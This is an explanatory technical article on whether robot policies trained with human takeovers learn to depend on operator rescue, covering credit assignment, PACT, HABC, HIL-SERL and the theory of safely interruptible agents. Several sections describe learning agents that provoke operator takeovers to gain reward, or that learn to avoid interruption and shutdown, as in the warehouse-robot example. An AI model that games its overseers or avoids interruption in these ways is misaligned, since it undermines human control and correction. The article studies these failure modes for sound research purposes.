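# Dependence on operator rescue in robots trained with human takeovers

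## Training a robot while a person stands ready to take over

Robots that handle objects or steer vehicles often run on a policy, a learned program that maps what the robot senses, such as camera images and the forces on its gripper, to what it does next. Many research groups train policies on the robot itself while a person, the operator, watches. The operator takes control when the robot is about to fail and later gives control back. The period when the operator's actions replace the policy's is a takeover, though many papers call it an intervention.

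Takeovers protect the robot and its surroundings, and they produce examples of good actions in situations that the policy handles badly. But the policy also gathers its experience while an operator prevents its failures, and many of these robots will later work without an operator. Do policies trained with takeovers come to rely on rescue, and do they then fail without it?

### Copying a demonstrator, and learning from a reward

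In imitation learning, a person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce the person's action for each recorded situation. The simplest form, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of observation and action. Its weakness is that the actions of the trained network, called the policy, determine what it observes next. If the gripper stops a centimeter too far to the left, the camera records an image that no demonstration contained. The next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further from anything in the data, a problem researchers call compounding error.

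Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify the problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation from the demonstrations, and T the number of steps in the task. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. With one wrong action in a thousand and a task of 200 steps, that is 40, whereas errors that stayed isolated would add up to 0.2. If training achieves the same small error in the situations the policy itself brings about, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total penalty when the expert takes every later action. If the expert gets back on course within a few steps, u is small.

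The worst case is more severe for robot motions because they are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for smooth, deterministic policies the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed that two measures cheaper than a standby operator can prevent this exponential growth. One is to have the policy choose a short sequence of actions and carry it out in full before choosing again, which works if the system is stable without feedback. The other is to add noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include corrections of small deviations. Because these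 corrections stay close to the demonstrated path, they are probably little help with a plug that has fallen off the table.

In reinforcement learning, a robot can learn without copying, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward that scores the result. On real robots, the informative part of the reward often arrives only at the end. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, finishing the task earned a positive reward and every other step incurred a small penalty. The learning program must then work out which of the many earlier actions contributed to the result. It commonly estimates an action's Q-value, the future reward that follows from taking that action in a given state, and shifts the policy toward actions with high Q-values. A robot that starts from scratch may need many attempts before its first success, and demonstrations and takeovers shorten that search.

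### One supervised attempt

In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to pick up a plug and push it into a power strip. An operator demonstrated each task successfully 20 times before training. Each training attempt began with the arm at a random position within fixed bounds. The policy received images from three cameras and readings of speed, force and gripper opening, and issued ten motion commands per second.

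Suppose the plug lands beside the socket and the arm keeps pressing. The operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm and can be pushed and twisted in all directions. The operator can nudge the plug into line and let go, which returns control to the policy, or can keep steering until the plug is in. The computer stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and marks it 1 if the human was in control or 0 if the policy was. Meanwhile, a second processor keeps retraining the policy, drawing half of its samples from all recorded steps and half from those under human control. The plug is then put back on the table, and the next attempt uses the slightly changed policy.

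Groups that rely on imitation usually retrain in rounds instead. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), the robot in the Sirius system worked with the current policy while the computer trained the next one on everything collected so far. Groups differ in what data they keep. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes recording only the takeovers for a clothes-folding model. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) kept whole attempts for a box-folding robot, and takeovers made up around 30% of the first round's data. Training on the takeovers alone made the box-folding policy worse, partly because the team happened to have recorded the demonstrations inside a cage and the takeovers without one, and the policy picked up on that difference.

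Human timing is also imprecise. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about 2 seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, so the mistake usually happens some time before the takeover. To account for this delay, the procedure in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), developed for a robot hand with many joints, lets the operator pick a moment from the last 5 seconds. The robot returns to its position at that moment, and the correction starts there.

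### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The loop goes back to DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced to remedy compounding error. A first policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches. The next policy trains on these new state-action pairs together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. At each step of data collection, a random draw can decide whether to execute the expert's action or the policy's, with the probability of using the expert's shrinking each round. In the simplest version, which often worked best, the policy has sole control after the first round.

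This works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, pointed out that people steer by feeling how the machine responds, and that a driver whose commands take effect only some of the time will overcorrect. Letting an untrained policy drive a real car is also dangerous. In their variant, human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human expert judges that the car has left the set of safe states. The expert then drives back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers enter the training data.

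Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They started with 10,000 recorded expert actions and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. The last round added fewer because the policy could by then mostly drive safely without help. In simulation, the policy learned faster and more steadily than policies trained with DAgger or behavior cloning. In a short test with a real car and simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road, while the behavior cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers considered this sample too small to support firm conclusions.

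When a person takes over under HG-DAgger, they cut the robot's failure short, so whatever would have followed never occurs. This drawback of the human gate matters for dependence. Under the simplest form of DAgger, by contrast, the policy continues into its own failures, and the expert labels what it should do there.

### The mixed behavior

The switch between operator and policy fits in one line:

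executed action = I · a_human + (1 − I) · a_policy

Here I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) wrote the rule in this form for simulated driving in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. Repeated over thousands of steps, the rule produces a mix of the policy's and the operator's behavior. Each action occurs either because the policy chose it and the operator allowed it, or because the operator chose it to replace an unacceptable one.

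Real handovers are a little messier than a switch from 0 to 1. The robot-hand procedure, for example, spends 2 seconds fading from the last command before the takeover to the operator's live one, so that the fingers do not jump. What determines I is more important. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models an operator who has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. In this model, a takeover becomes more likely the further the operator's own best action surpasses what the operator expects of the robot, minus a term for the effort of stepping in. The absence of a takeover therefore suggests that the robot was doing well enough. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The quality of the robot's momentary action hardly differed between takeovers and other moments, but takeovers followed a period in which the robot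 had stopped making progress or had lost ground.

Either way, I depends on what the policy does, unlike DAgger's coin toss, whose odds are unaffected by the policy's behavior. When a person decides whether to take over, the policy can make takeovers more or less frequent through its own actions. If its training rewards whatever leads to success, it can in principle learn to cause them.

In unattended deployment, I is always 0, so the policy acts alone even though the states, actions and successes in its training data came from the mixture. The assisted success rate is the share of attempts that succeed when takeovers are allowed, and the unaided success rate is the share that succeed when nobody may step in. The gap between them can be wide. Liu and colleagues reported an assisted success rate of 100% for their human-robot team, so they measured the policy separately, without help.

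### What counts as dependence on rescue

A rescue is a takeover or a reset that turns a coming failure into a success or a fresh attempt. Dependence on rescue is behavior that the policy learned because someone stepped in during training, and that works only if someone steps in again. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a car near the edge of the road steers off it, forcing the human to take over and drive properly. Steering off the road therefore leads to good driving when a human is ready to take over, but it would put the car in the ditch if the policy drove alone. Li and colleagues trace the danger to the value estimate, which predicts how well the policy does with human takeovers, although engineers will deploy the policy without them.

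A policy that has not learned its task looks much the same from outside as one that depends on rescue, because both fail when working alone. The weak policy, however, would have failed even if no operator had ever been present. In tests of the plug task without human help, the policy trained with HIL-SERL, a widely used reinforcement-learning method with takeovers, inserted the plug in 0% of attempts, and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 5%. HG-DAgger copies the operator's actions and assigns no value to the policy's own, so the policy has no way to learn that provoking a takeover leads to reward, and its low score must have another cause. HIL-SERL's low score could have either cause, and telling them apart would require examining what the policy does just before it fails.

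Takeovers do not have to produce dependence. Luo and colleagues' own method reached unaided success rates between 91.7% and 100% on the same five tasks, and on plug insertion the takeovers fell to zero during training. This is good evidence that training with takeovers is not harmful in itself, but weaker evidence that it is safe by default, because the method deliberately lowers the estimated value of actions taken just before a takeover.

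### Three routes to a gap

Dependence in the strict sense arises when training credits the robot for rescued attempts. An attempt often gets a single label, success or failure. If the operator saves it, a simple learning rule credits every step, including the mistake that made the takeover necessary. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, warn that this reinforces the mistakes that prompted the takeover. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, describe the same fault as an inflated Q-value for the actions before the takeover.

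An operator who always steps in early keeps the robot out of serious trouble, so the data contain no examples of getting out of it. This can happen even when no credit is wrongly assigned. Kelly and colleagues got a rough indication of the harm by starting their trained driving policy in simulated situations where its networks disagreed by more than a threshold drawn from late takeovers. It collided 12 times as often per meter as it did from more familiar starting points, and left the road 20 times as often. The networks tend to disagree more where data are sparse, but these situations may also be harder to drive in, so missing data may not explain the whole difference. *RePO-VLA* (2026) argues that recordings of recoveries give a policy the coverage of bad states it otherwise lacks.

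Human resets happen between attempts, when a person returns the robot and the objects to a starting arrangement. Luo and colleagues list them among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning on physical robots, and some groups try to do without them. For example, *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) mentions RoboClaw, a system whose robots reset their own scenes while collecting data. The formula for the executed action doesn't include resets, because I covers only the steps within an attempt. A robot can therefore finish training with an intervention rate of zero, meaning that the operator controlled no time steps, and still need a person to reset the scene after every attempt.

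Missing recovery data and human resets can leave a policy unable to recover from failures even if it never learned to rely on rescue. If the plug was never on the floor during training, the policy has no useful response when it lands there, but its behavior need not be aimed at getting a person to pick it up. Penalizing the policy for provoking takeovers would not fix this, because it would still lack experience with the plug on the floor.

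## How a takeover raises the learned value of the mistake before it

Reinforcement learning spreads a reward at the end of an attempt over the actions that came earlier. If an operator rescues an attempt and it earns that reward, the mistake that led to the takeover can receive some of the credit, even if nobody labels the individual steps.

### How the reward travels backward

Many reinforcement-learning methods for robots train two neural networks side by side: the policy, and a critic that estimates Q-values. For each recorded step, the learning program moves the critic's estimate for the state and action toward the Bellman target:

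r + γ · Q(next state, next action)

Here r is the reward for that step, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98 and ten commands per second, a reward about 3.4 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. Each target contains the estimate for the following step, so a reward at the end first raises the value of the last action, then the one before it, and so on toward the start.

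Suppose the policy jams a plug against the rim of a socket, and the operator takes over and seats it in five steps. Only the last step earns a reward, which is 1. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, the operator's last action is worth 1, the one before it 0.98, and the first of the five about 0.92. The policy's push against the rim, one step earlier, earned no reward, but it led to a state in which the next action was worth 0.92, so its target value is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 0.90. If the plug would have stayed jammed without the operator, the correct value of that push for a robot working alone is 0.

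The formula can use the recorded next action, as it does here, or the action the current policy would choose. With the policy's action, the operator's success raises the value of the mistake less directly. A high value for the mistake can also be correct, because once the policy can free a jammed plug by itself, jamming the plug only delays the task a little.

Teegavarapu and colleagues added a bonus to the reward for every step under operator control, to draw the policy toward what people did. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid with an imperfect simulated expert, a single critic spread the bonus to all the squares the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck on its way to the goal. In simulated robot tasks, success fell as the bonus grew. The remedy was a second critic that learned from the task reward alone. The first critic still received the bonus but took the value of the next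 state from the second, so the bonus could not spread to steps before the takeover. Success then held steady for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. These results clearly show that value can spread backward from a takeover, but only for an added bonus. The ordinary task reward can still spread backward through the operator's actions in the second critic.

### A careful and a hasty approach

An inflated value does harm when it changes which action the policy prefers. Suppose a robot can approach the socket carefully, which takes 10 steps and succeeds alone 70% of the time, or hastily, which takes 6 steps and succeeds alone 20% of the time. The operator rescues 95% of the failures without adding any steps, and γ is 0.98. The value of each approach is its chance of success times γ raised to the number of steps. Under supervision, the careful approach has a value of (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95) × 0.98¹⁰, or about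 0.805.

| | Careful approach | Hasty approach |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 70% | 20% |
| Success with the operator | 98.5% | 96% |
| Value alone | 0.572 | 0.177 |
| Value with the operator | 0.805 | 0.850 |

The operator shrinks the difference in success from 50 percentage points to 2.5, which is small enough for the four steps saved to outweigh it. A policy that follows the supervised values therefore chooses the hasty approach, and its unaided success rate drops from 70% to 20%. Its assisted success rate drops only from 98.5% to 96%, which would be easy to miss. The operator's workload would be a better warning, because the operator would have to rescue 76% of attempts instead of 28.5%.

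The reversal requires a reliable and quick operator. If the operator rescued fewer than about 85% of failures, the careful approach would again have the higher value. The same would happen if each rescue added six steps, a little over half a second at ten commands per second. Real rescues often take longer than that, so discounting gives some protection against small shortcuts, but less against large ones. With 40 careful steps against 10 hasty ones, the hasty approach would have the higher value even if every rescue added 20 steps. Penalizing the policy for each takeover would also lower the value of the hasty approach.

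### Lowering the value of the mistake

In June 2026 Liu and colleagues presented PACT (Preference-calibrated Actor-Critic Training), which tries to remove the undeserved credit. It divides a rescued attempt into a normal segment, where the policy makes ordinary progress, a suboptimal segment, where it goes wrong, and a human segment, where the operator is in control.

To find where the policy goes wrong, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. The suboptimal segment begins where this estimate falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends when the estimate has risen for three steps in a row, or just before the takeover if that never happens. The flagged movements look worse than the rest, pointing on average 64 to 83 degrees away from the nearest demonstrated movement, depending on the task, compared with 39 to 55 degrees for normal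 segments.

For every step in the suboptimal segment, PACT then uses a lower target:

corrected target = r + γ · Q(next state, policy's next action) − ω · A

A is the amount by which the critic rates the policy's action above the operator's in the state where the operator took over, or zero if it rates the operator's higher. The weight ω rises from about 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at its end, because the last actions before a takeover are the most likely to have caused it. If the critic rates the policy's action at 0.80 and the operator's at 0.70, the last flagged step loses 0.10 and the first loses about 0.005. PACT also changes how the policy learns, pulling its action at the moment of takeover toward the operator's and away from its own.

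A critic can rank the two actions correctly at the takeover and still greatly overvalue the earlier mistake. A is then zero, so the correction changes nothing. PACT also assumes that the operator's action is better than the robot's, which is often but not always true. When Teegavarapu and colleagues scored people's corrections with a well-trained reference critic, the human action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the person.

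Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks using a real robot arm. Each cell lists the HIL-SERL figure first and the PACT figure second.

| Task | Success rate | Intervention rate | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press down a toaster handle | 85.0% → 95.0% | 43.6% → 19.1% | 23.2 → 21.4 |
| Insert a block into a slot | 73.0% → 90.0% | 45.3% → 32.5% | 51.8 → 30.3 |
| Pick a banana from a plate | 67.0% → 95.0% | 35.8% → 26.1% | 75.0 → 46.6 |
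| Move an eggplant to a plate | 55.0% → 70.0% | 54.9% → 36.6% | 110.8 → 94.5 |
| Move a part from peg to peg | 10.0% → 62.5% | 56.0% → 47.2% | 142.6 → 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% → 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% | 80.7 → 63.0 |

PACT did better on every measure in every task. However, Liu and colleagues do not say whether the operator could step in during the final success tests, so the success rates may include runs where the operator helped.

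The best evidence that credit was part of the problem comes from the block task, where Liu and colleagues removed one half of PACT at a time. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 80% without the change to the policy's learning and 60% without the correction to the critic. The effect is large, but it was measured on one task at one early point in training, so it mainly concerns learning speed.

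They also compared the critics' estimates in flagged segments with the discounted reward that the same attempts went on to earn. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114 on average, and PACT's were too low, by 0.042 to 0.152. But the operator helped to earn that reward. A critic that valued the hasty approach at 0.850 would match the reward earned with the operator's help, but would overstate the approach's unaided value by 0.67. HIL-SERL therefore probably overestimates what a robot would earn alone by more than these figures. PACT's lower estimates may be closer to the unaided values, which nobody measured.

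### Withholding credit for the outcome

Another option is to keep the final outcome from affecting the mistake's learned value. Fang and colleagues did this in HABC (Hierarchical Advantage-Weighted Behavior Cloning), also from June 2026. HABC improves a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model imitates its own successful steps, giving more weight to those that a critic rates as improvements. One part of the critic estimates the chance of success from the current state and learns from each attempt's success or failure label.

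Every step of the attempt gets that label if nobody took over. Otherwise, only the policy's own steps after the last takeover get it. The mistake is therefore not labeled a success when the attempt succeeds, and the operator's correction is not labeled a failure when the policy fails later. The operator's actions still serve as examples to imitate and help train a second part of the critic, which estimates how many steps remain until success.

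This rule also introduces a bias, because the labeled attempts are no longer a fair sample. If the operator in the example with the two approaches took over and finished every failing attempt, only unaided successes would carry labels, and both approaches would look certain to succeed. Fang and colleagues avoided this extreme because their operators rescued only about half of the failing attempts, and the others entered the data as failures. With that policy, the apparent success rates in the example would be about 82% for the careful approach and 33% for the hasty one. Both are too high, but they are in the right order.

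Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot with 50 trials per task. The three tasks were putting a marker in a pencil pouch and zipping it, opening a paper bag and inserting a bottle, and filling a snack bag and pulling its drawstring. Before any training on its own attempts, the model succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of trials. After three rounds of 100 attempts each, HABC raised this to 60%, 78% and 22%, the best results among five methods with the same training budget. With further rounds, the best versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%, though these results are partly due to the extra data and to selecting the best version.

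No comparison isolates the effect of the labeling rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from it. The closest comparison is with a baseline called Imit-Recap, which ignores takeovers when it assigns credit. But Imit-Recap also uses a single critic and discards every step below a threshold, whereas HABC gives steps different weights, and any of these differences could explain why Imit-Recap did worse. The effect of the part of the critic that estimates the remaining steps was isolated well, and removing that part made successful attempts longer by 32 to 162 frames on average.

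ReF-HIL, which reached unaided success rates above 90%, combines similar ideas. Luo and colleagues take up to ten of the policy's actions before each takeover and train the critic to rate them below a reference action learned from successful human control. Two other measures raise the value of undervalued human actions and assign low values to states the operator marks as hopeless. Removing all three cut success at routing two cables from 95.0% to 46.7%, but the ranking was never removed alone. In one attempt they examined, which the robot had completed alone, the critic without these measures rated the early steps far too low. Some of ReF-HIL's advantage may therefore come from raising the value of good actions rather than lowering the value of mistakes.

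### Success without a correction

The main evidence against a serious problem comes from HIL-SERL, the method that PACT and ReF-HIL were designed to improve. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind ReF-HIL, describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They used the same kind of target for every step, including mistakes before a takeover. If inflated values always led to dependence, their policies should have failed once the takeovers stopped.

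The trained policies succeeded in every trial of every task, with 100 trials for most tasks and 10 for the complete assembly of a shelf. The tasks included pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and flipping an object in a pan. Fitting a timing belt onto pulleys took 6 hours of training, and each of the other tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours. The intervention rate fell to zero during training, so the successes late in training did not depend on takeovers.

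Takeovers even seem to have been necessary for some of this. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the same algorithm reached 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard. The result for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower has no bearing on dependence, because the robot learned that task without takeovers. The policies could also deal with some trouble alone. When the researchers forced the grippers open in the middle of a task, the robot grasped the part again and carried on. These recoveries suggest that the policies did not need a person whenever something went wrong, although the researchers reported no success rate for them.

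The operators' behavior may explain part of this success. Luo and colleagues warn HIL-SERL users against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, because this makes the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. Their own operators gave long takeovers at first and shorter ones as the policy improved. In their experience, the policy learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

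The two approaches to the socket show why this advice makes sense. Suppose the operator only frees the plug, once per attempt and without adding steps, and the policy then has to finish the task at its usual success rate. The careful approach is now worth about 0.735, well above the hasty one's 0.312. The mistake is credited with the reward only if the policy itself succeeds after the correction. HIL-SERL's results are therefore good evidence for training with brief corrections, but they do not show what happens when an operator habitually finishes the task.

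### Lasting dependence or slower learning

Other groups got much worse results from HIL-SERL. Its success rate averaged 58.0% in the PACT comparison and ranged from 0% to 16.7% on the five ReF-HIL tasks. The difference in training time is a plausible reason. HIL-SERL trained for an average of 81 minutes in the PACT comparison. In the ReF-HIL comparison, it followed the same update schedule as ReF-HIL, which reached 90% success in only 18 to 63 minutes.

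HIL-SERL does better with more training time. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a computer. HIL-SERL reached 100% success after about 5 hours, while their method reached 99% in 30 minutes. On two simulated assembly tasks, HIL-SERL reached 100% after 3.2 and 3.9 hours, in tests where the policy worked alone. If takeovers had taught the policy to depend on rescue, it lost that dependence as training went on.

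Wang and Wang's own method is an even more direct test, because its critic learns from the rewards that recorded attempts earned, including the rescued ones. These are the supervised values that favor the hasty approach in the example, yet the policies reached 96% to 99%. Newer attempts probably correct the values as rescues become rare, since they increasingly record what the policy can do alone. The PACT measurements partly fit this account. On the harder tasks, HIL-SERL's value estimates peaked early and then slowly declined, but they were still too high when training ended.

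This self-correction works only if rescues become rare. In the example they would not, because the hasty policy keeps failing and the operator keeps saving it, so its value stays at 0.850 throughout training. Lasting dependence of this kind would show up as an intervention rate that stops falling while unaided success stays low. The closest match among these results is HIL-SERL's attempt to move a part between pegs in the PACT comparison, which reached 10% success after 143 minutes with the operator in control for 56% of the steps. But a task that is simply hard to learn would produce the same numbers, and training stopped too early to distinguish dependence from difficulty. So far, these studies support the claim that misplaced credit slows learning, but none demonstrates lasting dependence.

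## Which learning rules take the operator into account

Two programs that learn from the same supervised attempts can produce one policy that works alone and another that needs the operator. The result depends on how each program estimates the value of the next step and which action it stores when the operator overrides the policy. Theoretical results are clear on both points, but they assume conditions that real robots do not meet.

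### A decision process with overrides

The usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor. The model assumes that the robot carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one function:

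P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the robot carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, it equals the policy's probability of choosing a. With an operator, it describes the combined behavior of policy and operator. It can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers cases such as worn-out motors or a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act.

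### What the rules converge to

The simplest learning programs keep a table with one Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each step, they move the entry for the executed action toward a Bellman target. Three rules differ only in the next action a′ that they use in the target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′
- Virtual Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the policy
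- Empirical Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually carried out next

Sarsa is named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Without an operator, virtual and empirical Sarsa are the same rule.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the original decision process, which has no overrides. For virtual Sarsa, the policy must also settle on the actions with the highest Q-values. Both rules learn from how the world responds to the executed action, no matter who chose it. To estimate the value of what follows, Q-learning uses the best next action, and virtual Sarsa uses the one the policy would choose. Neither rule accounts for the operator's future overrides, so the finished policy is the best one for a robot that nobody overrides.

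Empirical Sarsa uses the operator's action in the target whenever the operator is in control. It learns the value of an action, assuming that the robot carries it out without being overridden and that the operator can still override later ones. In the earlier example of two approaches to a socket, the resulting policy would choose the hasty one.

Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt constructed a case in which the override happens only if the policy always chooses a certain action. That action is the best one until the policy chooses it every time, at which point the override makes it a bad one.

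Q-learning can also learn to prefer the hasty approach, but only because the finished policy can free a jammed plug itself, using the movements the operator made while steering the arm. If the operator instead straightens the plug by hand, there is no robot action to learn from.

Other methods maximize the total reward directly, without the table. Evolution strategies, for example, try many slightly different policies and move toward the ones that get the most reward. The total includes the effect of every present and future override, so the result is the best policy for a robot working with its operator. Langlois and Everitt note that such methods are fairly rare, because ignoring the individual steps makes learning much harder.

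### The earlier result on interruptions

The finding about Q-learning and Sarsa comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which studied how a robot's learning changes when a person can interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong were mainly worried that the robot would learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes inside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. This gives the robot a reason to stay inside, although the operator never meant to discourage it from going out.

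Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such a learner neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so the definition covers dependence on rescue. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the next action actually executed, lacks it.

Their counterexample for Sarsa has a discount factor of 0.5 and two options. The first gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but leads through a state where an interruption can force an action with no reward. If this happens at least half the time, the second option's value falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to choose the first. Updating Sarsa with a next action drawn from the policy, rather than the forced one, fixes this problem. Langlois and Everitt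 call this version virtual Sarsa.

Langlois and Everitt extended the result to overrides that depend on the policy in any way. They also showed that Q-learning ignores the operator and Sarsa does not because the two methods use different next actions in their targets. Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from the actions of another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy that is acting. That distinction doesn't explain the difference, because virtual Sarsa is on-policy too and converges to the same values as Q-learning.

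### Whisky on the way to the goal

Langlois and Everitt illustrated the theory with a version of Whisky-Gold, a simulated board that Jan Leike and colleagues designed. Their version is four squares wide and two high, with a bottle of whisky between the start and the goal. Moving over the bottle earns a small reward, but from then on a random move replaces the policy's choice 90% of the time, and most of the random moves lead away from the goal.

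In every training run, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced policies that headed for the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy produced policies that went around it. Drinking is the worse choice here because the random moves do happen. Q-learning gets this wrong because it calculates the value of the squares beyond the bottle as if the policy would still be in full control there.

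The overrides in this experiment are harmful, while an operator's are meant to help. If the bottle instead triggered a takeover by an expert who steered straight to the goal, Q-learning would ignore the expert, and empirical Sarsa would have a reason to go for the bottle. A robot that will later work alone needs to ignore overrides, but ignoring them is a mistake if they continue after training.

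### Proposed and executed actions in the log

These results assume that the program stores the action the robot carried out. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it were given the policy's chosen action instead, because it would then treat the random moves as part of how the board works. For a robot with a helpful operator, the same change makes even Q-learning learn to rely on rescue.

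Two steps from an attempt to insert a plug are enough to show this. Both are in the replay buffer, the store of recorded steps that the program learns from.

| State | Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug jammed on the rim | Push | Shift left (operator) | 0 | Plug over the hole |
| Plug over the hole | Push | Push (policy) | 1 | Plug inserted |

Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and the discount factor is 0.98. Pushing when the plug is over the hole gets a value of 1 whether or not the program stores executed actions. If it does store them, shifting left from the rim gets 0.98 and pushing there stays at 0, so the policy learns to shift the plug, which also works without an operator.

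If the program stores proposed actions, pushing against the rim gets the 0.98 and shifting left stays at 0. The policy keeps pushing, and without an operator the plug stays jammed. More data of this kind would not help, because every time the policy pushes, the operator shifts the plug and the log again records pushing as the action that freed it. If the policy tries the shift itself, that also gets 0.98, so the two actions tie and the policy does not learn to prefer the shift. Researchers who study safety filters, programs that replace a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones, call this kind of tie action aliasing.

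Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, put the same point in a formula. If Φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a, the learner faces a world with these probabilities:

p_filtered(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, Φ(s, a))

The critic can learn about the filter only through its effects on the data, so it treats the filter as part of the environment's physics. If an operator replaces the filter, Q-learning still finds the best policy for the environment recorded in the log, as its convergence theorem guarantees, but that environment always includes an operator.

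People are also less consistent than filters. They often step in after the robot has gone a while without progress, so the same proposed action in the same state may prompt a takeover one time and not the next. This is harmless if the program stores executed actions. Orseau and Armstrong note that interruptions may depend on past events without breaking the model, because they change the robot's behavior, not its environment.

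### Why some programs store the proposal

On-policy methods need actions that the current policy chose, so they cannot learn from the operator's actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that these methods must therefore pair the policy's proposed action with the outcome of the filtered one. They warn that the policy "may grow dependent on the safety filter", but accept this for their drone because the filter stays on after training. Off-policy methods can store either the proposed or the filtered action.

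Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record an overridden step. The program can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized proposal and the executed action as separate records. They compared the four methods on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Storing only the penalized proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

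Storing the executed action helped only when the filter substituted the safe action closest to the proposal, and hurt when it substituted a random safe action. These results are weak evidence about which action to store for a robot that will lose its operator, because the drone's filter was meant to stay in place. The poor result with random substitutes may also not apply to operator corrections, which are usually much better examples than random actions.

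Storing the executed action can take some care. The Open Dynamic Robot Initiative's *Desired vs Applied Action* page describes software that keeps two versions of each command, because safety checks on torque and speed may alter the command before it reaches the motors. The program can read back the applied version. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the trainable network only adds a correction to a pretrained policy's action, while the operator's command replaces the whole action. A program that stored the network's correction with the outcome of the operator's command would repeat the mistake with the plug.

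### Where current robot systems fit

HIL-SERL, from Luo and colleagues, computes its target with an action drawn from the current policy, as virtual Sarsa does, and adds human corrections as off-policy data. In theory, it should therefore end up with a policy that works without the operator, which is consistent with its high success rates after long training. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, so it is also consistent with the inflated values that other groups measured during training.

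Critics that learn from recorded returns (the rewards received over the rest of an attempt), such as Wang and Wang's, are closer to empirical Sarsa. These returns still reflect the operator's later help, even when the executed action is stored.

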